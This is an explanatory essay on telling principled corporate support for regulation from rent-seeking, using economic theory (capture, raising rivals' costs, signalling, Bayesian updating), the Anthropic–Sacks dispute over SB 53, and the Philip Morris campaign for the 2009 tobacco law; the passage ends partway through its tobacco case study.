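# Telling principled support for regulation from rent-seeking

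## Why an endorsement alone does not reveal a company's motive

Companies usually resist regulation, but sometimes they ask for it, as several of the largest AI companies have done. A company may ask because it thinks its product is dangerous and wants the public protected. It may also expect the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself, or hope that a mild law now will prevent a harsh one later. Economists have studied self-interested requests for regulation since the 1960s and have called them rent-seeking since 1974. Political scientists have worked on the related problem of how to find out what a lobbyist wants when the lobbyist has reasons to hide it.

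A recent dispute shows how hard it is to infer a company's motive from an endorsement. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The next month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. A day later, judging by its headline, Dave Lee's column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) traced the dispute to the company's convictions. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also replied, in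 a post quoted by Gizmodo, that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard. Sacks had left the White House post by August 2026 but was still making the accusation, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported.

Sacks and Lee could agree on everything Anthropic did and still disagree about why.

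### Rents, rent-seeking and capture

In economics, a rent is income above what it would take to keep a person or an asset in its present use. Econlib's economics encyclopedia gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for $130,000, and so collects $20,000 of rent. Governments can also create rents. Suppose a city issues 1,000 taxi licences and then refuses to issue more while its population doubles. Fares go up, and every licence holder earns more without providing a better service. Rent-seeking means spending effort to gain income through government rules instead of by producing something of value, as taxi owners do when they hire a lobbyist to defend the cap.

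In 1967, Gordon Tullock explained why rent-seeking is a loss to society, at a time when economists treated a monopolist's extra profit as a mere transfer from customers. Tullock (2003) retold his objection in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* using the example of a firm that could earn $100 from a monopoly and would willingly spend $99 to get it. Its books would show a profit of only $1 because the other $99 would have gone into winning the monopoly.

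The term "rent-seeking" comes from Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which studied import licences in India and Turkey. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they did not need. Krueger estimated rents of all kinds in India at 7.3 percent of national income in 1964. She also remarked in passing that most people who seek rents do not see themselves as doing so, and that firms mix rent-seeking with their ordinary business. If she is right, an executive's sincerity is weak evidence about whether the company is seeking rents.

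Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules or regulators toward its own interest and away from the public's. Scholars trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of cash because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. So he predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and he pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

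This claim is too strong as a general law. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, called it false in ProMarket and listed rules that industry had fought and lost. Carmakers, for example, strenuously opposed the 2014 requirement for rearview cameras, which was projected to cost more than $600 million a year, but regulators adopted it anyway. Sunstein chose his own examples and had a hand in many of the rules, but they are enough to show that the claim does not hold "as a rule". They are less helpful for interpreting an endorsement, because in each case industry opposed the rule.

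### Three explanations for one endorsement

Principled support means backing a rule because it benefits the public, and continuing to back it when the backer loses more from the rule than it gains. The second condition is needed because anyone can favour a public benefit that is also profitable.

Excluding rivals is the form of rent-seeking in which a company backs a rule because it burdens competitors or entrants more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described how this can pay. When a rule makes small firms' production more expensive, they produce less and the market price rises. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, derived the condition under which a firm gains:

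Δp > Δc

Here Δp is the rise in the market price and Δc is the rise in the firm's own cost per unit. If a reporting rule adds $1 to a large firm's unit cost and $4 to its small rivals', and the price rises by $3, the large firm makes $2 more on each unit and the small ones make $1 less. Salop and Scheffman point out that, in the extreme case, a mandatory standard can shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm. In the 1984 model, a rule that raises every firm's costs can also raise every firm's profits, because it works like an agreement to cut output. A company can therefore pay substantial compliance costs and still profit from the rule.

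Forestalling is the form of rent-seeking in which a company backs a weak rule, or regulation in general, to prevent a stronger rule. The company may not be concerned with its rivals. Even if it would prefer no law, it may support a proposal because it expects a stricter law if it does nothing.

People who study AI policy disagree about which kind of rent-seeking to worry about. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, sees both motives at work but thinks pressure from competitors is probably the bigger one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others, which is closer to forestalling than to what Sacks alleged.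 In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the high fixed cost of training pushes the market for the most capable models toward natural monopoly. If so, a modest paperwork duty adds little to the barrier already facing companies that want to lead the market, and the companies it could hurt are more likely to be smaller ones behind the frontier.

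### Why "we want rules" fits all of them

A company that supports regulation on principle will say that it wants rules. So will a company that hopes the rules will burden its rivals, and so will one trying to forestall stricter rules, since a reputation for reasonableness gives it access to legislators as they write the bill. An endorsement is easy to make and useful to all three, so it doesn't reveal which motive a company has.

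*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) uses Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly that Congress passed in 1965, to show how the public record can mislead. Business-friendly Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Medicare, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support one major part of it. A historian with only those facts would conclude that business wanted Medicare, and some scholars have drawn similar conclusions about welfare programs in general.

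Broockman read congressmen's papers, the files of business groups and the minutes of closed committee sessions, and found the opposite. In 1960 the American Medical Association and business groups had helped to pass a small program of medical aid for the poor, hoping to head off the larger plan. In 1962 John Byrnes, later the senior Republican on the House committee that handled the bill, was advising colleagues to call Kennedy's Medicare program unnecessary. After the 1964 election gave Medicare's supporters the votes, Byrnes offered a substitute, a voluntary federal insurance plan that covered doctors' visits. In March 1965 the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, surprised everyone by adding the Byrnes plan to the administration's bill. Byrnes, according to one person present, "just sat there with his mouth open".

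Byrnes endorsed his own plan in a closed session, so a researcher might easily think he was being candid. No single document would have shown otherwise. Broockman could tell that the endorsement was insincere because he compared the positions that the same people took at different dates and, in Mills's case, before different audiences.

Motives can also be mixed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both backed laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws brought them business. R Street applies this pattern to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, but acknowledges that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. Both motives can exist inside one company. A safety researcher may want a bill because of the danger,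 a colleague in finance may like what it will do to a competitor, and the chief executive may have both reasons for supporting it.

A gain to the company also doesn't show that the rule is bad. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's example of US drug approval, which may well protect patients even though large firms can afford it far better than small innovators. Sunstein makes a similar point about airlines that already protect their passengers: they would like a law forcing cheaper competitors to do the same, and that law might still be good.

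### The four tests

What can be found out is how a company behaves when public benefit and private gain pull apart. Four tests look for such moments.

- The burden test is whether the supported rule would change the advocate's own conduct and cost it money, relative to its rivals. A principled backer will accept a rule that hits itself hardest, a company that wants to exclude rivals will look for one that hits them harder, and a company that is forestalling will prefer one that barely touches its own business.
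- The threshold test is which companies a rule's size limits and exemptions cover, and whether the advocate shaped them to its advantage. A principled backer will want the lines to follow the danger, even if that leaves its competitors outside; a company excluding rivals needs those rivals inside, and one that is forestalling wants lines that leave its own products mostly alone.
- The consistency test is whether private lobbying, trade associations and political spending match the public statements. They should match for a principled backer, while a company that is forestalling will praise regulation in public and work through others to weaken it; a company excluding rivals may pass, because it really does want the rule.
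- The tightening test is whether support survives when legislators make a proposal stricter or when it becomes likely to pass. A principled backer stays unless the change defeats the rule's purpose, a company excluding rivals stays as long as the extra burden falls mainly on others, and a company that is forestalling drops out or discovers a milder alternative.

None of these is conclusive alone. Salop and colleagues note that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs, their rent-seeking explanation fails, but this does not establish the public-interest explanation. Forestalling, which their model leaves aside, remains possible. Exemptions are also hard to interpret. Stigler found that the smallest refiners received oil import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, against 3.8 percent for the largest. He considered this typical because small firms have more influence in politics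 than in the market. An exemption for small companies may therefore come from the legislature, so it is weak evidence of the motives of a large company that accepted it.

### Some terms from AI and from legislatures

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own exact definition. Lawmakers often base that definition on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. California's bills have used a threshold of 10^26.

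Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it develops or releases a product. It goes well beyond a duty to publish a safety plan, and it is the policy closest to the entry controls that worried Stigler.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal rule can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. So a company that calls for "a federal standard" could be asking for more regulation than exists now or for less, and only the text of the proposed standard would show which.

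Companies and advocacy groups can also register formal positions on a bill. "Support if amended" means the company will back the bill once legislators make the changes it names. "Oppose unless amended" means it will fight the bill until they do. Neither label reliably shows whether the company wants the bill to pass, so opposition needs the same testing as support. Broockman lists withholding support as a standard bargaining move, since a group that already prefers the bill to no law may still object in the hope of better terms. The amendments requested in a "support if amended" letter, meanwhile, might gut the bill.

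### Why the older cases come first

There is usually no way to check a judgment about an AI company's motive, because little of what AI executives say to each other about legislation is public. But lawsuits made public Philip Morris's internal papers, including some on why the company came to support federal regulation, and an undercover recording caught an ExxonMobil lobbyist discussing the company's support for a carbon tax. In those cases one can apply the tests to what outsiders could see at the time and compare the result with what insiders were saying. Byrnes's closed-session endorsement shows the risk of trusting any single inside document, but a series of such documents, written over several years for different readers, is about the best evidence of motive that anyone is likely to get.

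## When support is costly enough to be evidence

A company with any of the three motives could endorse a bill, but two economic theories help distinguish the motives. The theory of cheap talk describes how much an interested party can convey when lying carries no penalty. The theory of costly signals describes acts that reveal what someone wants because a person who wanted something else would find them not worthwhile. An endorsement can be cheap talk or a costly signal, depending on the bill and the company's influence over it.

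### Cheap talk

Legislators rely on AI companies for much of what they know about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognize their own ignorance and turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, though those companies have a stake in the answer. Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled relationships of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines cheap talk as communication in which nobody can verify the message and the sender can lie without direct cost.

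Cheap talk can still be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the sender and the receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the message had carried no information. Sobel and Crawford showed that between these extremes, the sender reports only a range within which the truth lies.

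Suppose the danger of a product is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the company knows it. A legislator wants the strictness of the rule to equal the danger, and the company wants it to be 0.1 lower. The legislator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the legislator sets the strictness at 0.35, the average danger in that range, and if it says "above", at 0.85. A company whose product has a danger of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no preference between them. Companies with safer products prefer 0.35, companies with more dangerous ones prefer 0.85, and none of them gains by lying. No more detailed report would be credible when the gap between what the two want is 0.1, and once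 the gap reaches 0.25, the legislator learns nothing from the company.

Now suppose the company wants the rule to be 0.1 *stricter* than the legislator does, because the rule would hurt its rivals. The dividing line moves to 0.3. "The danger is high" then covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and the legislator should respond with 0.65 instead of 0.85. The right response to the warning therefore depends on which way the company leans, and the legislator can't learn that from the warning.

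### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied employers who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his main example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and doesn't make either group better at the job. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

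A less productive worker does better without the education if 1 > 2 − y\*. A more productive worker does better with it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever

1 < y\* < 2

If y\* is 1.5, a less productive worker ends up with 0.5 after paying for the education, compared with 1 without it. A more productive worker ends up with 1.25 after paying for it. So only the more productive workers get educated, and employers can tell the groups apart.

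A signal separates the groups only if it costs one more than the other. Spence points out that if education cost both groups the same, employers could learn nothing from it, yet everyone might keep buying it because employers would pay less to anyone who stopped. Corporate safety pledges could become just as uninformative once legislators expect one from every company, because each company would then have to publish one to avoid suspicion.

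Signals can also fail because the right amount isn't available. In an example of Spence's, workers can buy only 1 or 3 units of education. One unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units cost the more productive workers more than they gain. Companies can face the same problem with legislation, because the only live bill in a given year may be so mild that any company can afford to endorse it, or so expensive that even a fairly public-spirited one declines.

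Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Large AI companies deal with legislators all the time, so an insincere endorsement could damage their credibility later. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, described this mechanism, called "tying hands", in a 2023 brief on signalling in AI. Someone ties their hands by making a public commitment that they will suffer for abandoning. But they suffer only if somebody notices the retreat, so a company commits itself only weakly when it endorses a bill in public and has a trade association fight it in private.

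### A model of endorsement

Endorsing a bill costs almost nothing in itself, but it may help to pass a law that costs a great deal. Five quantities capture the trade-off:

- r is what the company gains in reputation by endorsing, whether or not the bill passes.
- p is the amount by which the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing.
- c is what it would cost the company to comply.
- m is what the company would gain in the market because the law burdens its rivals.
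- v is the value that a principled company puts on the public benefit.

All of them except p are in the same unit, say millions of dollars. A self-interested company gains r for certain and changes the odds of a law worth m − c to it, so it endorses if

r + p(m − c) ≥ 0

A principled company also counts the public benefit, so it endorses if

r + p(m + v − c) ≥ 0

An endorsement separates the two kinds of company when the second condition holds and the first fails. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

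m < c − r/p ≤ m + v

The middle term is the compliance cost minus the reputational gain, scaled up more when the company has less influence. It must be larger than what a self-interested company would gain in the market, but no larger than that gain plus the value a principled company places on the public benefit.

The table shows what each kind of company gains or loses by endorsing, first with r = 1, c = 10, m = 2 and v = 9, and then with one of those values changed.

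| Case | Self-interested company | Principled company | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence p = 0.1 | +0.2 | +1.1 | Both |
| Influence p = 0.2 | −0.6 | +1.2 | Only the principled one |
| p = 0.2, milder bill (c = 3) | +0.8 | +2.6 | Both |
| p = 0.2, large gain over rivals (m = 12) | +1.4 | +3.2 | Both |

The first two rows differ only in how much the company's endorsement improves the bill's chance of passing. The greater influence in the second row is enough to stop the self-interested company from endorsing it. That company endorses the bill only when p is below r/(c − m), here 0.125, because the reputational gain then outweighs the small added risk of ending up with an expensive law. Endorsing a bill that one can't help to pass is therefore weak evidence of motive.

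p is the company's influence over the outcome, not the bill's chance of passing. It is close to zero if the bill is certain to die in committee or already has the votes to pass. A company can therefore endorse a bill late and get credit for its support while barely changing the bill's chance of passing. Endorsements are most informative while the outcome is open and legislators care what this particular company thinks. Their value as evidence depends on the company's own estimate of p, which outsiders have to guess.

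The third row shows why the tightening test works. A self-interested company backs the bill when compliance costs 3 but drops it when an amendment raises the cost to 10, while a principled company keeps backing it.

The model treats r as fixed, but r depends on how much credit the public gives for endorsements. If the public gave none, r would be zero, and a self-interested company would never endorse a law that costs it more than it gains. Every endorsement of such a law would then be sincere, so people would have good reason to start giving credit for it, and self-interested companies would start endorsing such laws to get the credit. Spence found a similar loop between what employers believe about education and how much education workers get.

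The same framework applies to opposition. A company may think a bill would do harm, in which case v is negative, and opposing the bill on principle would be a costly signal if the law would make the company money. If the law would instead cost the company money, we would expect it to oppose the bill whether it was self-interested or sincerely disliked the bill.

### When the law pays for itself

In the table's last row, the law burdens rivals so heavily that m exceeds c. The self-interested company then endorses the law at any value of p, so no amount of influence or attention will distinguish it from the principled one.

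*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) looks at how often this might happen in climate policy. In its model of a two-firm market, stricter regulation raises both firms' costs, but one firm still profits from the regulation if its cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. A smaller advantage is not enough, because the market share the firm gains does not make up for its higher production cost.

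Aluminium producers differed in how much they relied on coal in 2009, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Alcoa, which had hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70 percent of its smelting, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, threatened to move to Mexico. To test whether the pattern was general, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded US firms and counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. A firm whose competitors were one standard deviation more concentrated in coal-dependent areas than average was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill, relative to the overall rate. The energy mix of the firm's own area made no significant difference.

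These are correlations, and location is a rough proxy for cost. Missing data also cut the main regressions to 2,722 and 531 firms. Still, if rivals' costs predict support better than a firm's own costs do, the fact that a law would be expensive for its backer is not enough to show that the support is principled. The burden test therefore compares the backer's costs with its rivals' costs.

The model also fails to account for forestalling. It compares the bill with no law at all, but a company may expect a worse bill to follow if this one fails. Suppose there is an even chance of a later law that would cost the company 30. Failure then has an expected cost of 15, which is more than the 10 the current bill would cost. With p = 0.2 and the other figures as before, the self-interested company gains 2.4 by endorsing (ignoring the later law's effect on its rivals). So before treating an endorsement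 as costly, one needs to know which other laws were likely if the bill failed.

### Updating on what a company does next

No single act proves whether a company's support for regulation is principled or rent-seeking, but an observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each act should change their view. They first need to estimate how often principled and rent-seeking companies would each act that way. All the figures here are illustrative.

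In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 300 are principled and 700 are self-interested. When a mild bill comes up, 90 percent of the principled companies (270) and 60 percent of the self-interested ones (420) endorse it. Of the 690 endorsers, 270 are principled, so an endorsement raises the probability that a company is principled only slightly, from 30 percent to about 39 percent.

Legislators now make the bill stricter. Of the companies that endorsed the first version, 60 percent of the principled ones and 10 percent of the self-interested ones support the new one. That leaves 162 principled companies and 42 self-interested ones, so the principled share of supporters rises to 162/204, or about 0.79. Supporting the stricter bill is much stronger evidence of principle than endorsing the first version, because principled companies are six times as likely as self-interested ones to do it,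 compared with one and a half times as likely for the first endorsement.

Dropping out is also informative. Of the 486 companies that endorsed the mild bill but declined to back the stricter one, 108 are principled, or about 0.22. That is lower than the initial 0.3 but well above zero, since a principled company can think an amendment is bad.

The result depends heavily on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who began by thinking that one company in ten was principled would put the probability that this company is principled at 0.5 after seeing both acts, and one who began at one in two would put it at 0.9. Different starting estimates may partly explain why David Sacks and Dave Lee interpret Anthropic's conduct so differently.

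Sorting companies into two kinds is a simplification, because one company can have both motives. The estimate is better understood as the chance that a company would keep supporting the rule if the rule stopped being profitable for it.

### Acts that could count as costly signals

Backing a stricter amendment is the clearest case in the model because it raises c, but it can still be profitable. In 2004 Colorado voters approved a requirement that utilities get some of their power from renewable sources. Xcel Energy, the state's largest provider, had opposed it. According to Kennard, Xcel then discovered that the rule was a far greater burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, and that it was gaining market share while easily meeting its own obligations. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for an even stricter standard. An observer using the figures above would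 have put the chance that Xcel was principled at about 0.79, even though its support had a good commercial explanation. More crudely, a company can back an amendment so severe that the whole bill fails, and get credit for toughness while avoiding the law.

A firm that complies with a rule before the law requires it spends money up front, so its support looks more convincing than a promise. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, showed how the firm can recover that money. In the model, a government doesn't know whether a clean technology is cheap enough to impose on an industry, and one of the two firms in the market is better at using it. If that firm adopts the technology voluntarily, the government may conclude that compliance is affordable and make it compulsory. The firm then earns back its early losses as its rival's costs go up. The government learns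 something true about the price of the technology from this costly signal, but the firm's motive is to raise its rival's costs. Denicolò found that firms may do this even when the tougher rule would leave society worse off. He also mentions that DuPont and Arco went beyond existing rules and called for stricter ones.

Early compliance can also be a way to forestall regulation. In *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance*, a polluter expects a lobbying fight with an environmental group and makes a small concession beforehand. The group then has less to gain from the fight, so it lobbies less. What the company asks for afterwards helps to separate the explanations. A company trying to forestall a law will argue that its voluntary measures have made one unnecessary. A company that still wants a law may be principled or may be trying to put its rivals at a disadvantage.

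Once a company has voluntarily built a testing programme or hired staff, it can endorse a law requiring the same thing at little extra cost, so c is close to zero. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid new compliance spending while their competitors have to catch up.

A company that accepts liability agrees to pay for harm its products cause. CSET would class this as an installment cost, one the company pays in the future instead of now. The cost depends on how likely the company thinks harm is and on whether a court could trace the harm back to it. A company that is confident in its product, or in its lawyers' ability to defeat claims, can accept liability cheaply without caring much about the public. A large company may also be able to carry a risk that would bankrupt a small one,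 which makes liability a burden on rivals. And a liability clause sometimes replaces broader claims that injured people could already bring, in which case the company benefits from accepting it.

Breaking with a trade association puts a company at odds with its allies, and perhaps its customers and investors. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two experts based in Europe thought that larger corporations may have more control over what the associations decide. So it is a bad sign when a large member stays silent while its association attacks a bill, and a better one when it openly dissents. But a company can leave one association and stay in others, or leave after the vote. It may also leave for a coalition with better prospects. The House based its 2009 climate bill on a draft by the US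 Climate Action Partnership, whose members included Alcoa, BP and Duke Energy. Those companies had broken with much of American industry, and in return they got to help write the bill.

### How common each motive is

The starting figure of 0.3 was invented. Two studies of industry influence on AI policy help somewhat in choosing a better one, though neither counted principled companies.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They described the ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy.

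The interviewed experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy against their competitors, and two of the three experts doubted that this was happening. One said that AI companies had no reason to build barriers to competitors before they had succeeded in selling their products, an argument that has quickly become outdated. The other thought such barriers irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars, which is a stronger argument for frontier companies than for the smaller ones behind them. Several experts also accepted that companies' support for regulation could be sincere, and one thought that some companies could fully support putting public health and safety first.

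The sample was small and not random, and the researchers contacted nobody who was working at a company that develops general-purpose models. They also chose to study only harmful influence. So the interviews are better evidence of which form of rent-seeking to expect than of how much corporate support is rent-seeking.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political contributions and "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories. The most common argument against regulation in the articles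 was that it stifles innovation, and the second most common was that it is red tape.

These numbers don't show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure its extent. Their definition is broad and includes, for example, companies that disregard existing copyright or privacy law. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also has no entry for a company that backs a strict law to burden its rivals, so the study could hardly have found that this was common.

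Both studies therefore suggest that self-interest in AI policy usually takes the form of forestalling or outright resistance. The interviews are the better evidence because the experts were free to name efforts to exclude rivals too. The mix of self-interested motives affects how strongly support for a stricter bill indicates principled ones. Suppose that 600 of the 700 self-interested companies in the earlier example are forestalling and 100 want to exclude rivals. Sixty percent of each group endorses the mild bill, and of those endorsers, 5 percent of the forestallers and 40 percent of the excluders also back the stricter one. The principled share among the remaining supporters is again 0.79, though the excluders now outnumber the forestallers by 24 to 18. If the proportions are reversed, with 600 excluders and 100 forestallers, the principled share is only 0.52.

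## Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In the 2000s Philip Morris USA, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. The company had gone to court to block federal regulation of its products, but in 2000 it changed sides and spent nine years lobbying for regulation. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the bill it supported, which Congress passed in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Lawsuits made many of Philip Morris's internal papers public, so we can compare an outsider's judgment of its motives with what its executives wrote at the time.

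### From opponent to supporter

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices that deliver a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. The company argued that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because drugs and devices must be safe and effective to stay on the market. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), so the FDA could regulate cigarettes only if Congress gave it the power.

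In 1998, Philip Morris at first supported an earlier tobacco bill from Senator John McCain. After McCain raised the companies' financial liability, Philip Morris led a $40 million industry campaign against the bill, which fell three votes short in the Senate, according to Wilson (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation Bill Is Expected to Pass Senate*.

In 2001, Philip Morris published its terms for regulation, which ruled out a ban and any design changes that would make cigarettes unappealing to adults. Two Republican bills that year came close to these terms, and the leading health groups opposed both bills. McDaniel and Malone (2005) report in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* that the groups' main worry was legal. If the FDA ordered a change and smoking fell slightly, a manufacturer could cite the fall as proof that the change had made cigarettes unpalatable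 and was therefore illegal to require.

In 2003 and 2004 Philip Morris negotiated with lawmakers and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading antismoking group. The resulting bill was much stricter, but the company endorsed it. It passed the Senate in 2004 but failed in negotiations with the House. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2007, and a closely related version became law. The table compares what Philip Morris wanted in 2001 (according to McDaniel and Malone) with the final law (according to the Congressional Research Service and Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), *Compromise or Capitulation*).

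| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | No power to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine | As the company wanted |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unpalatable | No such limit on the FDA |
| Warnings on packs | Text only | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Still allowed | Forbidden without FDA approval |
| Products sold as less risky | Judged by the effect on individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population as well |
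| Claims of "reduced exposure" to toxins | A separate, easier route to approval | As the company wanted |

### Who the provisions burdened

People called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" mainly because of its advertising limits. The Washington Examiner's *The Marlboro Monopoly Act of 2009* (2009) attributes the nickname to the other tobacco companies. The law ended brand sponsorship of sporting and entertainment events and restricted advertisements in magazines with many young readers to black text on white. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 percent of the market, needed advertising to win smokers away from Marlboro. A Morningstar analyst quoted in NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* in early 2007 said Reynolds did not want to "be stuck at 10 percent market share with Camel".

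But the advertising limits also threatened Philip Morris. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, points out that less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market. If sales fell by 5 percent, a company with half the market would need 52.6 percent of what remained to sell as many cigarettes as before. A 1998 settlement with the states had already left the industry few places to advertise, so further limits might change little. Barker thought the law would help Philip Morris overall but still called the split in the industry a mystery.

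The approval rules for new products favoured established brands. Anything on sale on February 15, 2007 could stay on sale. A newer product needed FDA approval unless the agency found that it was a minor modification of an existing product or "substantially equivalent" to one. To approve it, the FDA had to find that selling it was appropriate for protecting public health. The Congressional Research Service could hardly imagine a conventional cigarette meeting that standard. For the first 21 months, companies could sell a new product while the FDA reviewed their claim of equivalence. In The New York Sun's *Loophole in Tobacco Regulation Bill Is a 'Gift' To Tobacco Companies*, a supporter of the bill named Zeller called a loophole of this kind a gift to the industry, while Senator Edward Kennedy's staff said it gave the FDA time to set up its tobacco division.

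The law put the heaviest burden on products unlike those already on sale. In a speech in the Congressional Record, *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina, where Reynolds and Lorillard had their headquarters, listed them: electronic cigarettes, dissolvable tobacco, and snus, a Swedish tobacco that users place under the lip. He said the bill banned these less harmful products and protected the deadliest ones. That was an overstatement, because the FDA could approve the products, but he was right that approval would be very hard to get.

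The cut-off date is the day sponsors introduced the 2007 version of the bill in the House, and Burr himself said it survived because somebody was "too lazy to change the bill". So although the date looks like something an incumbent would ask for, it is poor evidence that Philip Morris designed the rule, whatever the company gained from it.

Menthol is different, because we know that the company bargained over it. The law banned flavours such as strawberry and clove but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a $70 billion market. Mike DeWine, the former senator who helped arrange the negotiations with Philip Morris, recalled that the compromise came on menthol, according to CorpWatch's *Cigarette Bill Treats Menthol With Leniency*. About three-quarters of Black smokers used menthol brands, compared with a quarter of white smokers. The National African American Tobacco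 Prevention Network first accepted the exemption to save the bill, but withdrew its support in May 2008 after what The New York Times' *Black Group Turns Away from Smoking Bill* (2008) described as a backlash among its members.

Philip Morris had the second-largest menthol brand, behind Lorillard's Newport, and Reynolds sold Kool and Salem. A menthol ban would have hurt Lorillard badly, so a company that cared only about hurting its rivals might well have welcomed one. Philip Morris got menthol exempted, which protected its competitors' sales as well as its own. The ban on other flavours affected much smaller brands.

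The limits on the FDA's powers also helped every large manufacturer. The agency could not ban cigarettes, require a prescription for them or reduce their nicotine to zero. It could still reduce nicotine to a non-addictive level, which would seriously threaten any cigarette company. States could not set their own product standards, except on fire safety, but they regained the right to restrict cigarette advertising.

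### The four tests on the public record

Suppose an observer in late 2008 ignored the internal papers and applied the four tests to what the company had said and done in public.

The burden test suggests that Philip Morris wanted to exclude rivals. The bill would have made the company stop using the word "light" and carry much larger warnings, but it would probably have burdened its rivals more. Analysts told NBC News that Philip Morris could absorb the cost of regulation more easily than smaller companies, and one thought it was "far ahead of its peers" in developing a less risky product.

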